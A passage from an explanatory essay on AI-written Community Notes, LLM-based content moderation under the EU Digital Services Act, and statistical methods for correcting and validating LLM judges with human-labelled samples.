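So other writers, including other bots, produced about 16% fewer Helpful notes than people alone had produced a year earlier. This figure is rough because the two counts don't cover exactly the same weeks. AI didn't necessarily cause the drop. Indicator reports that only 29% of the people who started writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later, before the AI writers arrived. Still, human writing seems to have shrunk while AI writing grew.

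### Do raters prefer AI-written notes?

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, compared 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with 392,451 notes from people, covering September 2025 to March 2026. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that got a final verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were Helpful.

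However, the AI accounts and the people mostly wrote about different posts. AI writers could choose only from posts that users had already singled out, while people could write about any post, and 17.6% of the people's notes didn't call the post misleading. Purnell also projects that about 6,193 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would become Helpful if people rated them. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the notes people skip are as good as the ones they rate, and volunteers can ignore a note they see no need for.

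Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by looking at AI and human notes on the same posts. The AI writer they built, which used Grok to search and GPT-5-mini to write, published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. People wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. This time the human notes did better, and 18.0% of them reached Helpful status compared with 13.1% of the AI notes.

But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note got 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore looked at the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The difference was nearly the same among raters on the left, but only about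 0.01 among those on the right.

The preference is also weaker than these averages suggest. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave the two notes equal ratings 71.0% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time.

Raters can tick boxes to explain a rating. They credited AI notes with better sources and more neutral language, but not with greater accuracy. In Li and Bakker's study, raters ticked "incorrect" in 22.7% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes and 22.9% of those of human notes. In Purnell's data, the figures are 31.9% and 31.6%. Raters tick that box only for errors they notice.

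The main weakness of the AI notes was that people often thought the post didn't need a note. Purnell describes a note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. This is an error in interpreting the post, the kind that human raters can catch.

The distinction between human and AI writers is also blurred, because some people cite Grok in their notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of notes from people cited Grok's page on X, compared with 0.4% of notes from the AI writer.

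### When Grok edits the note

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts when an experienced note writer flags a post. People rate the note and suggest changes, and Grok decides which suggestions to adopt in the next version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions that had appeared by 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

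Raters scored the final versions higher than the first drafts, so the suggestions seem to have helped. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. One reason is that few people rate them. The median note had five raters across all its versions, while a single version needs about ten. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second. Still, 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note, so even a low success rate added something.

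Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement and 4% of those that objected to the use of AI. This seems reasonable, since an objection to AI doesn't help to improve a note. The measurement is less reassuring, because De and colleagues used a version of Grok, with instructions from X's own software, to decide whether Grok had adopted each suggestion. If Grok wrongly treats a suggestion as adopted, this check may repeat the error.

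### Does Helpful mean true?

The best evidence that Helpful notes are accurate comes from Allen and colleagues (2024) in the medical journal *JAMA*. They examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and, as Miller and colleagues report, found 97% of them entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and the subject has plenty of official sources. The studies by Purnell, Li and Bakker, De and colleagues, and X's own engineers all measured whether people liked AI-written notes, and none checked a sample of the notes against the facts.

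One of the most productive AI writers wrote an inaccurate note about a video of a "No Kings" protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a screenshot of the note spread the false claim before raters had finished rating it. Ratings can't prevent this, because volunteers have to see a note to rate it.

The opposite error, in which a true note never becomes Helpful, is much more common. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes had included none for the candidate Spencer Pratt. The claim was plainly false, and it could be checked against an outside answer, like the 41,212 votes in the earlier example. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X showed none of the fifty notes written to correct it. The algorithm treats a true note that one side rejects the same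 way it treats note A.

A study in *Science Advances* in July 2026 found the same pattern in 1.9 million notes from 13 countries. Community Notes was poor at surfacing corrections on polarising subjects, including elections, which the study attributed to the algorithm's design. Better wording may help somewhat. In Purnell's data, 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But AI writers choose their cases, and some political cases are easy, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

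The quota rewards them for choosing easy ones. DiResta built her own bot to correct false claims about the 2026 midterm elections. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check each other's work, and she approves each note before it goes to raters. Many official websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist reports what an election office has already published. When it corrected a false story about the politician James Talarico, only five people rated its note. More than a hundred notes had appeared on the main posts about the story, and when she looked, about 2% of them were rated Helpful.

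A bot with results like these soon loses its quota, so DiResta's bot also began writing about health. Its notes on harmless topics, such as what causes body odour, do well, but its notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe do not. Anyone running a bot to write about elections therefore has a reason to have it write about harmless topics as well, to keep its quota.

Helpful status is thus fairly good evidence that a note is true, at least for notes written by people, but its absence is hardly evidence of anything. Poynter (2024) examined a sample of posts from the US election day in 2024, before AI could write notes, and found that only 29% of the posts a fact-checker could have checked carried a Helpful note. A third of the Helpful notes were on posts that made no checkable claim.

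### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

These gaps matter more when a company relies on notes alone. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US program of fact-checking by independent organisations and adopt notes modelled on X's. The notes now appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Fact-checkers protested in an open letter that month. They pointed out that many notes never appear because they depend on political consensus instead of standards of evidence, and that Meta could have kept both systems. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, criticised the company for announcing the change hastily. It asked Meta to keep comparing the notes with professional fact-checking, especially where false information could endanger people.

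Notes rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so the two systems are not really alternatives. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes about falsehoods that others have already documented are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. AI writers seem to rely on fact-checkers even more. In Li and Bakker's study, 3.9% of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers and they publish less, AI writers will have less to cite, and the volunteers who rate their notes will have less to check them against.

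## Content moderation, where the standard is a written rule

Community Notes add information to a post and leave it up. Platforms also do content moderation, which means deleting or hiding posts and suspending accounts that break their rules. A moderation decision is correct if it applies the platform's rule as the platform intends. The truth of the post may not matter, since a genuine photograph can break a rule against gore and a silly rumour can be allowed.

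Suppose a platform bans "false claims about vote counts" and somebody reports the post that lists 41,212 votes and 40,900 registered voters. Both numbers are right, but the post hints at fraud. The people who wrote the rule decide whether a hint counts as a claim. A moderator who guesses their answer wrongly has made a mistake, even if the guess was a sensible reading of the rule's wording.

The law limits how platforms apply their rules. Some posts are illegal even if a platform's rules allow them. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, also requires platforms to respect users' fundamental rights when enforcing their rules, according to the text published by the Council of the EU.

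### From the public rule to the published error rate

A rule against nudity might go through these steps:

1. The platform publishes the rule, "Don't post adult nudity."
2. Policy staff write a longer internal guideline, which deals with paintings, breastfeeding and blurred photographs. A language model can help them find unclear wording.
3. The staff label a small number of posts themselves, as a gold set.
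4. Raters or a language model label thousands more. Engineers use these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. Alternatively, they give the guideline to a language model and skip this training.
5. The software checks new posts, and the platform removes the ones it flags or has a person look at them first.
6. Some authors appeal, and the platform reviews its decision, perhaps with the help of software.
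7. The platform publishes the number of removals, appeals and reversals. It may also use a language model to estimate how many rule-breaking posts are still up.

The rule's meaning can change at any of these steps. The staff may forget an exception, or the raters may misunderstand one. A classifier then applies the rule as the raters understood it when they labelled the data, perhaps a year ago. Interpreting an error rate from step 7 therefore requires knowing whose reading of the rule the platform used to decide what was an error.

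### Language models that read the rule

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early way to use a language model in steps 2 to 4. Policy experts wrote a guideline and labelled a few examples. GPT-4 was given the guideline, but not the experts' labels, and labelled the same examples. Where the labels differed, the experts prompted GPT-4 to explain its labels, looked for ambiguities in the guideline and rewrote it. They repeated this until they were satisfied. OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

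In the first round, the comparison shows how well the guideline conveys the experts' intentions to GPT-4. Later rounds are harder to interpret. Suppose the rule is "Don't sell weapons", and GPT-4 flags an advertisement for a hunting knife that the experts had allowed. They could add that hunting knives are fine, which is what they had always meant. Or they could adopt GPT-4's judgment and ban hunting knives. Agreement rises by the same amount either way, but in the second case the model has changed the platform's rule.

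Rewriting a guideline to fit a small gold set can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. If GPT-4's answers differ from 15 of 100 labels and the staff write an exception for each, its answers may then match all 100 but be no better than before on the next 100 posts. The staff would need to test it on newly labeled posts to find out whether it had improved.

OpenAI also suggested training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels to handle large volumes of content. That model would learn GPT-4's reading of the rule, including any misreadings, and testing it against more of GPT-4's labels wouldn't reveal them.

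By 2025 OpenAI was offering models that read the rule each time they make a decision. Gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run, takes a policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which never see the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. A platform that changes its rule on hunting knives has to retrain a traditional classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard it can edit the policy text instead.

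Training, as well as the wording of the policy, can influence these verdicts. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched the correct judgements of human experts. The tool therefore learned something about how those experts interpret policies. If the public models learned similar interpretations, they may apply them to a gaming forum's rule on cheating, even though the people who wrote the rule might have meant something else.

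OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online safety group ROOST, advises developers on how to phrase policies so that the model reasons well about them. The advice is useful, but a forum that follows it may end up with one version of its rules for members and another for the model, and somebody then has to make sure that the two mean the same thing.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from an internal test in which each model applied several policies to a text at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels for every policy.

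| Model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made the safeguard model | 32.5% |

The scores understate how often a model judges a single policy correctly. If there were five policies and mistakes on them were unrelated, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't estimate the accuracy per policy on the real test.

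These gold labels were OpenAI's own. The company also tested the models on two public datasets, where it is less clear whose reading they had to match. One was a moderation dataset OpenAI had released in 2022. For this test the company used its current internal policies but adapted one to allow for changes made since then. Otherwise a model could have been marked wrong for applying the current rule correctly. The other was ToxicChat, a collection of messages users had sent to a chatbot. For this OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on some of its own policies, so some of the models' "errors" may just be differences between OpenAI's idea of toxicity and that of the people who labelled the messages.

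OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. They are also faster and cheaper. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner evaluates. Safety Reasoner, which applies the written rule, never receives content that the classifiers miss.

The reasoning that accompanies a verdict is also unreliable. OpenAI's technical report warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A platform that passed this reasoning on to users could tell someone that they had broken a rule that doesn't exist.

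### Consistency, speed and the moderators' health

In 2023, OpenAI made three good arguments for using AI in moderation, but it offered little evidence for them and had an interest in selling the models.

The first is consistency. People interpret a long guideline differently, and some take longer than others to learn about changes. A single model is likely to treat similar posts more consistently, but if it misunderstands the guideline, it may do so everywhere. If 10% of moderators wrongly think that the rule bans hunting knives, a platform with 1,000 advertisements for them will remove about 100. A model that makes the same mistake could remove all 1,000. However, a mistake this concentrated is easier to notice, and the staff may be able to correct it with one sentence.

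The second advantage is speed. When a new kind of scam appears, a platform can change the rule instead of collecting examples and retraining a classifier. But frequent changes also make the platform's statistics harder to compare over time, since removing a post that was allowed in March may be correct in April.

The third argument, and I think the strongest, is that exposure to harmful material can cause moderators emotional exhaustion and stress.

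People would still have to see some of this material to make gold sets and check the software, but far less than if they reviewed every post.

### What appeals miss

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 10,000 of them break a rule. The system removes 9,000 posts, 8,000 of them rightly. It has therefore removed 1,000 posts that broke no rule and missed 2,000 that did. Authors appeal against 1,500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 450, all of them real mistakes. The platform could now publish several figures:

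| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that succeeded | 450 ÷ 1,500 | 30% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 450 ÷ 9,000 | 5% |
| Removals that were wrong | 1,000 ÷ 9,000 | 11% |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 | 20% |
| All posts handled correctly | 997,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 99.7% |

The first two figures come directly from the platform's records. For the other three, somebody has to find out which posts really broke the rule, including posts that drew no appeal. The 2,000 missed posts appear in the appeal figures only if people report them and then complain when the platform leaves them up. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that removed nothing would score 99%.

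*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was wrongly blocking at least somewhat more material than before.

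That seems likely, although more lenient reviewers could also have led to more successful appeals. Since actions and successful appeals both roughly doubled, the share of actions reversed on appeal would have changed much less than the share of appeals that succeeded. Neither figure measures the share of actions that were wrong, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly blocks never appeal.

Davy distinguishes operational metrics, which count what a system did, from evaluation metrics, which require people to judge whether it was right. Two evaluation metrics are precision, the share of removed posts that broke a rule, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. In the example above, precision is 89% and recall is 80%. In 2019 a group of experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish such figures rather than rely on appeals alone. Facebook answered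 that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures.

The company had a point, because forcing a choice between "allowed" and "not allowed" can distort a score, as Guerdan and colleagues showed. But it could have reported ambiguous posts separately, and according to Davy, it already used internal metrics that did this.

### Estimating what is still up

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can check a random sample of removals. Missed posts are harder to count. In the example, 2,000 of the 991,000 posts still up break the rule, or about 0.2%, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of the remaining posts at random would find about 20 violations. Having a language model do the reading is therefore appealing.

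If the model that removed the posts also checks what is left, it will probably miss the same 2,000 violations again and find almost none. A different model may overestimate how many remain. Suppose it catches 80% of the missed violations and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the innocent posts. It then flags 1,600 violations and 4,945 innocent posts, which together are 0.66% of all the posts still up, more than three times the true share.

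The team can correct for this if it knows the model's error rates, using the same formula that *Hard or Mislabeled?* needed for its volunteer. But the result is very sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the team assumes that the model wrongly flags 0.4% of innocent posts rather than 0.5%, its corrected estimate rises from 0.2% to 0.33%. People would have to check thousands of posts to measure the false-alarm rate that precisely.

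OpenAI uses language models in a similar role. To find out how often its safeguard models gave unsafe replies when used as chatbots, it had other models grade the replies against its policies. In a difficult test on non-violent illicit activity, the graders passed 67.4% of the replies from gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. OpenAI's technical report doesn't say how often people agreed with the graders, so the figure reflects the graders' reading of the policy. (OpenAI doesn't recommend using these models as chatbots.)

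### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA obliges platforms to publish some of these figures and gives users several ways to challenge a decision:

- Article 15 requires reports at least once a year, with the number of complaints and reversals. Where a platform uses automated moderation, it must also give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".
- Article 17 requires the platform to give users its reasons for a restriction, including whether it used automated means.
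- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which the platform may not take solely by automated means.
- Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform.

Article 15 gives no formula for accuracy or error. Its wording alone would allow the platform in the example to report an error rate of 5% or 11%, or an accuracy of 99.7%. Davy calls the information platforms have published under this provision so far "essentially meaningless". He also notes that the Act's required metrics closely resemble what large companies were already publishing voluntarily.

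Even under Article 20, the model that removed the posts could also recommend how to decide the appeals. Suppose it repeats 80% of its mistakes and hurried staff approve whatever it recommends. The platform then reverses only 90 of the 450 wrong removals, and its reported reversal rate falls from 5% to 1%. The worse appeals process makes the platform look more accurate. A regulator might well decide that such staff were not really supervising the process, but the published figures wouldn't show this.

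The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report in a common format, using templates that apply from July 2025. Platforms may correct a published report, for instance after changing how they calculate a figure, but they must mark each version and keep all of them public for five years. Readers can therefore find out whether an error rate improved because the method changed.

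The first reports in this format were due in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that outsiders can now compare these reports with the Commission's database of moderation decisions. The comparison should reveal bookkeeping errors, but it can't reveal wrong moderation decisions, because a wrong removal counts as one removal in both places.

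For a long time outsiders couldn't verify platforms' reports, and critics regarded them as public relations. Zornetta (2026) considers the independent audits under Article 37 one of the Act's most significant responses to this problem. The audits could in principle check a sample of moderation decisions. Davy finds that the first audit reports don't yet properly address how to measure whether moderation works.

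Most of the figures available so far are about appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's count that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The example had the same reversal rate, and 11% of its removals were wrong. With a different number of appeals, the same 30% could occur with a much higher or lower error rate.

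### What outside reviewers find

The bodies that hear disputes under Article 21 decide them independently of the platform's staff and software. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine of them. They must be financially independent of platforms and users, and their members' pay must not depend on the outcome. Users usually pay little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins.

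The best data come from Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains that the centre started with a grant from the trust that administers the Meta-funded Oversight Board. Its results don't suggest much favouritism towards Meta, since it has overturned Facebook's and Instagram's decisions about as often as other platforms'.

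Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) lists more than 1,500 decisions, over three-quarters of which went against the platform. But the Centre finds for the user by default if a platform doesn't supply the disputed content, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that about two-thirds of the decisions against platforms were defaults. If these fractions are exact, about 375 decisions went against the platform after a review and 375 went in its favour, so platforms lost about half the cases that the Centre reviewed.

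Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, more clearly separates default decisions from those made after reviewing the content. Of 10,285 decisions, 7,378 (72%) were defaults. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
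|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Under 150 | 35% |

None of these percentages is a platform's general error rate, because people bring the cases they think they can win. More than 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed cases came from three groups that campaign against hate speech or collect evidence of it, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. Platforms also chose which content to hand over, or at least failed to hand over the rest, and they supplied it in very few of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts.

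The differences between subjects are more informative. They suggest that platforms enforce rules on restricted goods too strictly and rules on hate speech too loosely, at least by the Centre's reading. The Centre overturned 65% of decisions to remove posts for breaking rules on restricted goods, but none of the 19 decisions it reviewed that left such posts up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. However, the sample of 19 is small, and the users who complain about each subject differ.

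Language may also matter. One of the three organisations, digiQ, reported hate speech that was mostly in Slovak and that automated filters had either missed or not assessed. The Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the reviewed cases. Language models can be much weaker in some languages than in others. On a general knowledge test in OpenAI's technical report, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 84% in French and 60% in Yoruba. The test didn't cover moderation or Slovak, so a platform would have to measure for itself how well the model moderates Slovak content.

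The Centre asks whether a platform's decision followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. When the Centre disagrees with a platform, the platform may have misapplied its rule, or the two may read the rule differently. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the image for adults, and Meta did.

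TikTok reacted differently to a decision about a news video. Someone had used AI to make the newsreader appear to say things they had never said about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still on TikTok in mid-April 2026.

TikTok was free to do so because the decisions of these bodies are not binding. Platforms only have to engage with them in good faith. Of the more than 1,000 decisions in cases from the three organisations, the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out.

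## Ways to keep a check independent

Users choose which moderation decisions to contest, so the outcomes of disputes can't give a platform's error rate. To estimate that rate, a team can pick items at random and have people label them without seeing any model's verdict. These labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to get more information from a few hundred of them, or to test a judge without any.

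### Correcting a judge with a random sample

Suppose the company's model explains why each of 10,000 claims is false, and an AI judge approves 85% of the explanations. The company picks 400 of them at random for people to assess. People approve 72% of the 400, while the judge approved 84% of the same ones. The judge was 12 points too generous on the sample, so the company takes 12 points off the overall figure:

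corrected score = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the sample

= 0.85 + (0.72 − 0.84) = 0.73

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and applied it to problems in fields from astronomy to census analysis. The method's guarantees need no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. Even if a judge is badly biased, the company can use the sample to measure the bias and subtract it.

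How precise the result is depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Here they disagreed on 64 of the 400 explanations. The judge approved 56 that people rejected, and rejected 8 that people approved. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate:

variance = (variance of judge's verdicts ÷ items judged) + (variance of human − judge ÷ human labels)

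= (0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 10,000) + ((0.16 − 0.12²) ÷ 400) ≈ 0.000377

The square root is 0.0194, and 1.96 times that gives a margin of 3.8 points. From the 400 human labels alone, the company would have reported 72%, give or take 4.4 points. Without the judge, it would have needed about 535 human labels to get the margin down to 3.8 points, about 135 more than it used. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so running the judge on another million explanations would hardly reduce the margin.

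*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the formula above with an adjustable weight on the judge's verdicts. At a weight of 1 the formula is unchanged, and at 0 the judge's verdicts have no effect. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The best weight here is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 72.7% with a margin of 3.6 points.

The correction applies only to the average. The company still doesn't know which of the other 9,600 verdicts are wrong, and it needs a new sample for each model, because a judge can overrate one model and underrate another. The 73% is also an estimate of what people would approve, so it includes any mistakes people make.

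Above all, the sample has to be independent of the judge. Suppose the raters see the judge's verdicts and adopt them in half the cases where they would have disagreed. The number of disagreements would fall from 64 to 32, and the corrected score would become 79%, give or take 2.8 points. This score would be less accurate, but its smaller margin of error would make the company more confident in it.

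Labels can lose their independence when a model produces them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 collections of code, of which only 15 had scores from human experts. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. All the models in the study came from one family.

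Some researchers skip the sample and correct for a particular bias, such as a judge's bias toward long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps only if the reference standard doesn't have the same preference. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores, people also tended to score longer summaries higher, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. On Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, the corrected judge found 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. GPT-4 also ranks detailed answers higher, so the corrected judge may have been worse or may only have agreed less with GPT-4.

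### Correcting from the judge's error rates

The same sample allows another calculation. People approved 288 of the 400 explanations, and the judge approved 280 of these, a true positive rate of 97.2%. It also approved 56 of the 112 that people rejected, a false positive rate of 50%. The formula that corrected for one volunteer's mistakes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* works here too:

corrected score = (judge's approval rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

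= (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (0.972 − 0.50) ≈ 0.74

The answer is close to 73%, but the margin is now about six points, which is worse than the margin without the judge. The false positive rate is based on only 112 explanations and could easily be off by nine points.

This formula is attractive because the company can use the error rates from a large earlier study instead of collecting a new sample. But it must then assume that the judge errs as often on the new model's outputs as on the old one's. Suppose a new model writes explanations that the judge tends to approve even when people would not, so that the false positive rate rises to 70%, and people would approve only 60% of the explanations. The judge approves 86%, and the company, correcting with the old error rates, reports 77%. Dietz calls for fresh human judgments in each round to prevent this kind of failure.

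Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to combine the benefits of both approaches. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using both the human labels and the judge's verdicts. They also restrict each error rate to a range that the human-labelled sample makes plausible, which stops a small sample from producing wild estimates.

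In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true figure) by up to about 9% compared with the other methods that did not group items. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and its gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is modest, since it would shrink a typical error of 3.8 points to about 3.6.

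If the range for an error rate is wrong, the estimate can be biased. Shen and colleagues show that more data doesn't remove this bias in the simplest case, where the range is a single value. The judge's false alarms matter most when failures are rare. If 5% of outputs are failures, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed detection rate.

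### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. Suppose the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges is right. Then no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many items the judge scores. The theorem applies to right-or-wrong scores on items drawn uniformly at random.

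Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and a judge's verdicts on those claims are also right 900 times. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 of the model's mistakes, and its own 100 errors are all false alarms. Only half of its 200 flags are then real, and people still have to find out what that share is. In this case, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 labels without them. If the judge instead misses 50 mistakes and raises 50 false alarms, each is worth only 1.25.

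How often a judge agrees with the correct labels is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approved 90% of its answers at random would give it the right score and be correct on 82% of the answers, but would save no labels.

Without correction, a judge can even rank better models lower. Suppose a judge is right about 800 of 1,000 true-or-false claims. Models A and B are right about the same 800, plus 50 more for A and 150 more for B. A agrees with the judge on 950 claims, the 800 they both get right and the 150 they both get wrong. B agrees with the judge on only 850, so it ranks lower despite being more accurate. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a test of general knowledge, judged ten leading models. Its ranking was badly out of order, though not reversed.

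In the experiments, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one, and were often far smaller. In the worked example, the judge agreed with people on 84% of explanations and the model succeeded on 72%, so the theorem's condition fails and the ceiling is higher, at 3.5. But even with the best weight, each human label was only as useful as about 1.5 labels would be without the judge.

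The models in those experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any model as long as judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge with the county's tally sheet can be far more accurate than a model that answered from memory, in which case the limit of two no longer applies. Evaluators who want to use fewer human labels would probably gain more from giving the judge good evidence than from looking for a better correction.

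### May a judge stand in for a rater?

Some teams want to replace human raters with a judge instead of correcting the judge's average. An 80% agreement rate with people doesn't establish whether this is justified, because individual raters also disagree with the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with each rater in turn. The test requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

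1. Leave out one rater. On each item, compare that rater's label and the judge's label with the labels of the remaining raters.
2. Count how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the rater does, and how often the rater matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
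4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance, ε, is there because a judge is cheaper than a person, and its size can decide the result. Suppose the judge and a rater tie on 70 of 100 claims, the judge does better on 14 and the rater does better on 16. The judge loses to this rater if ε is 0.1 but wins if it is 0.2. The bigger allowance for experts makes economic sense, but it also lets a judge replace an expert with a larger shortfall than it could have against a crowd worker.

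Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now superseded, on ten datasets. The results depended heavily on what the raters were asked to notice. In images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

The original test requires the same group of people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement changes on a scale similar to kappa's. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%, so if agreement among the human labels is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56 when the judge's labels are included.

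Of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset, 71 passed. When the researchers let each judge use the best of up to five ways of prompting, 95 passed, although choosing the best of several attempts probably let some pass by luck. Every judge passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews. None passed on the Loneliness dataset, where agreement among people was 0.90 and swapping in even the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

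One dataset of small photographs also had its original labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with the judges' accuracy. People were right 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, but human raters are mostly right on tasks like naming the object in a photograph.

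When most raters are wrong, these tests favour a judge that makes the same mistake. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as true and false, the ideal judge by their measure always predicts the majority's label. If the raters all accept a forged quotation as real, a judge that spots the forgery loses on that item. Omar and colleagues likewise describe bias shared by people and the judge as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

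The test is also unreliable when human agreement is very low. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the people's agreement fell below 0.1, because it could hardly lower that agreement further. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Even a judge that passes may make many of the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

### Judges that contradict themselves

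A team without human labels can check whether a judge contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes two measures. For each question, the judge compares six answers in all 15 possible pairs, once in each order. The first measure is the share of pairs on which its preference changes with the order. The second measures circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking.

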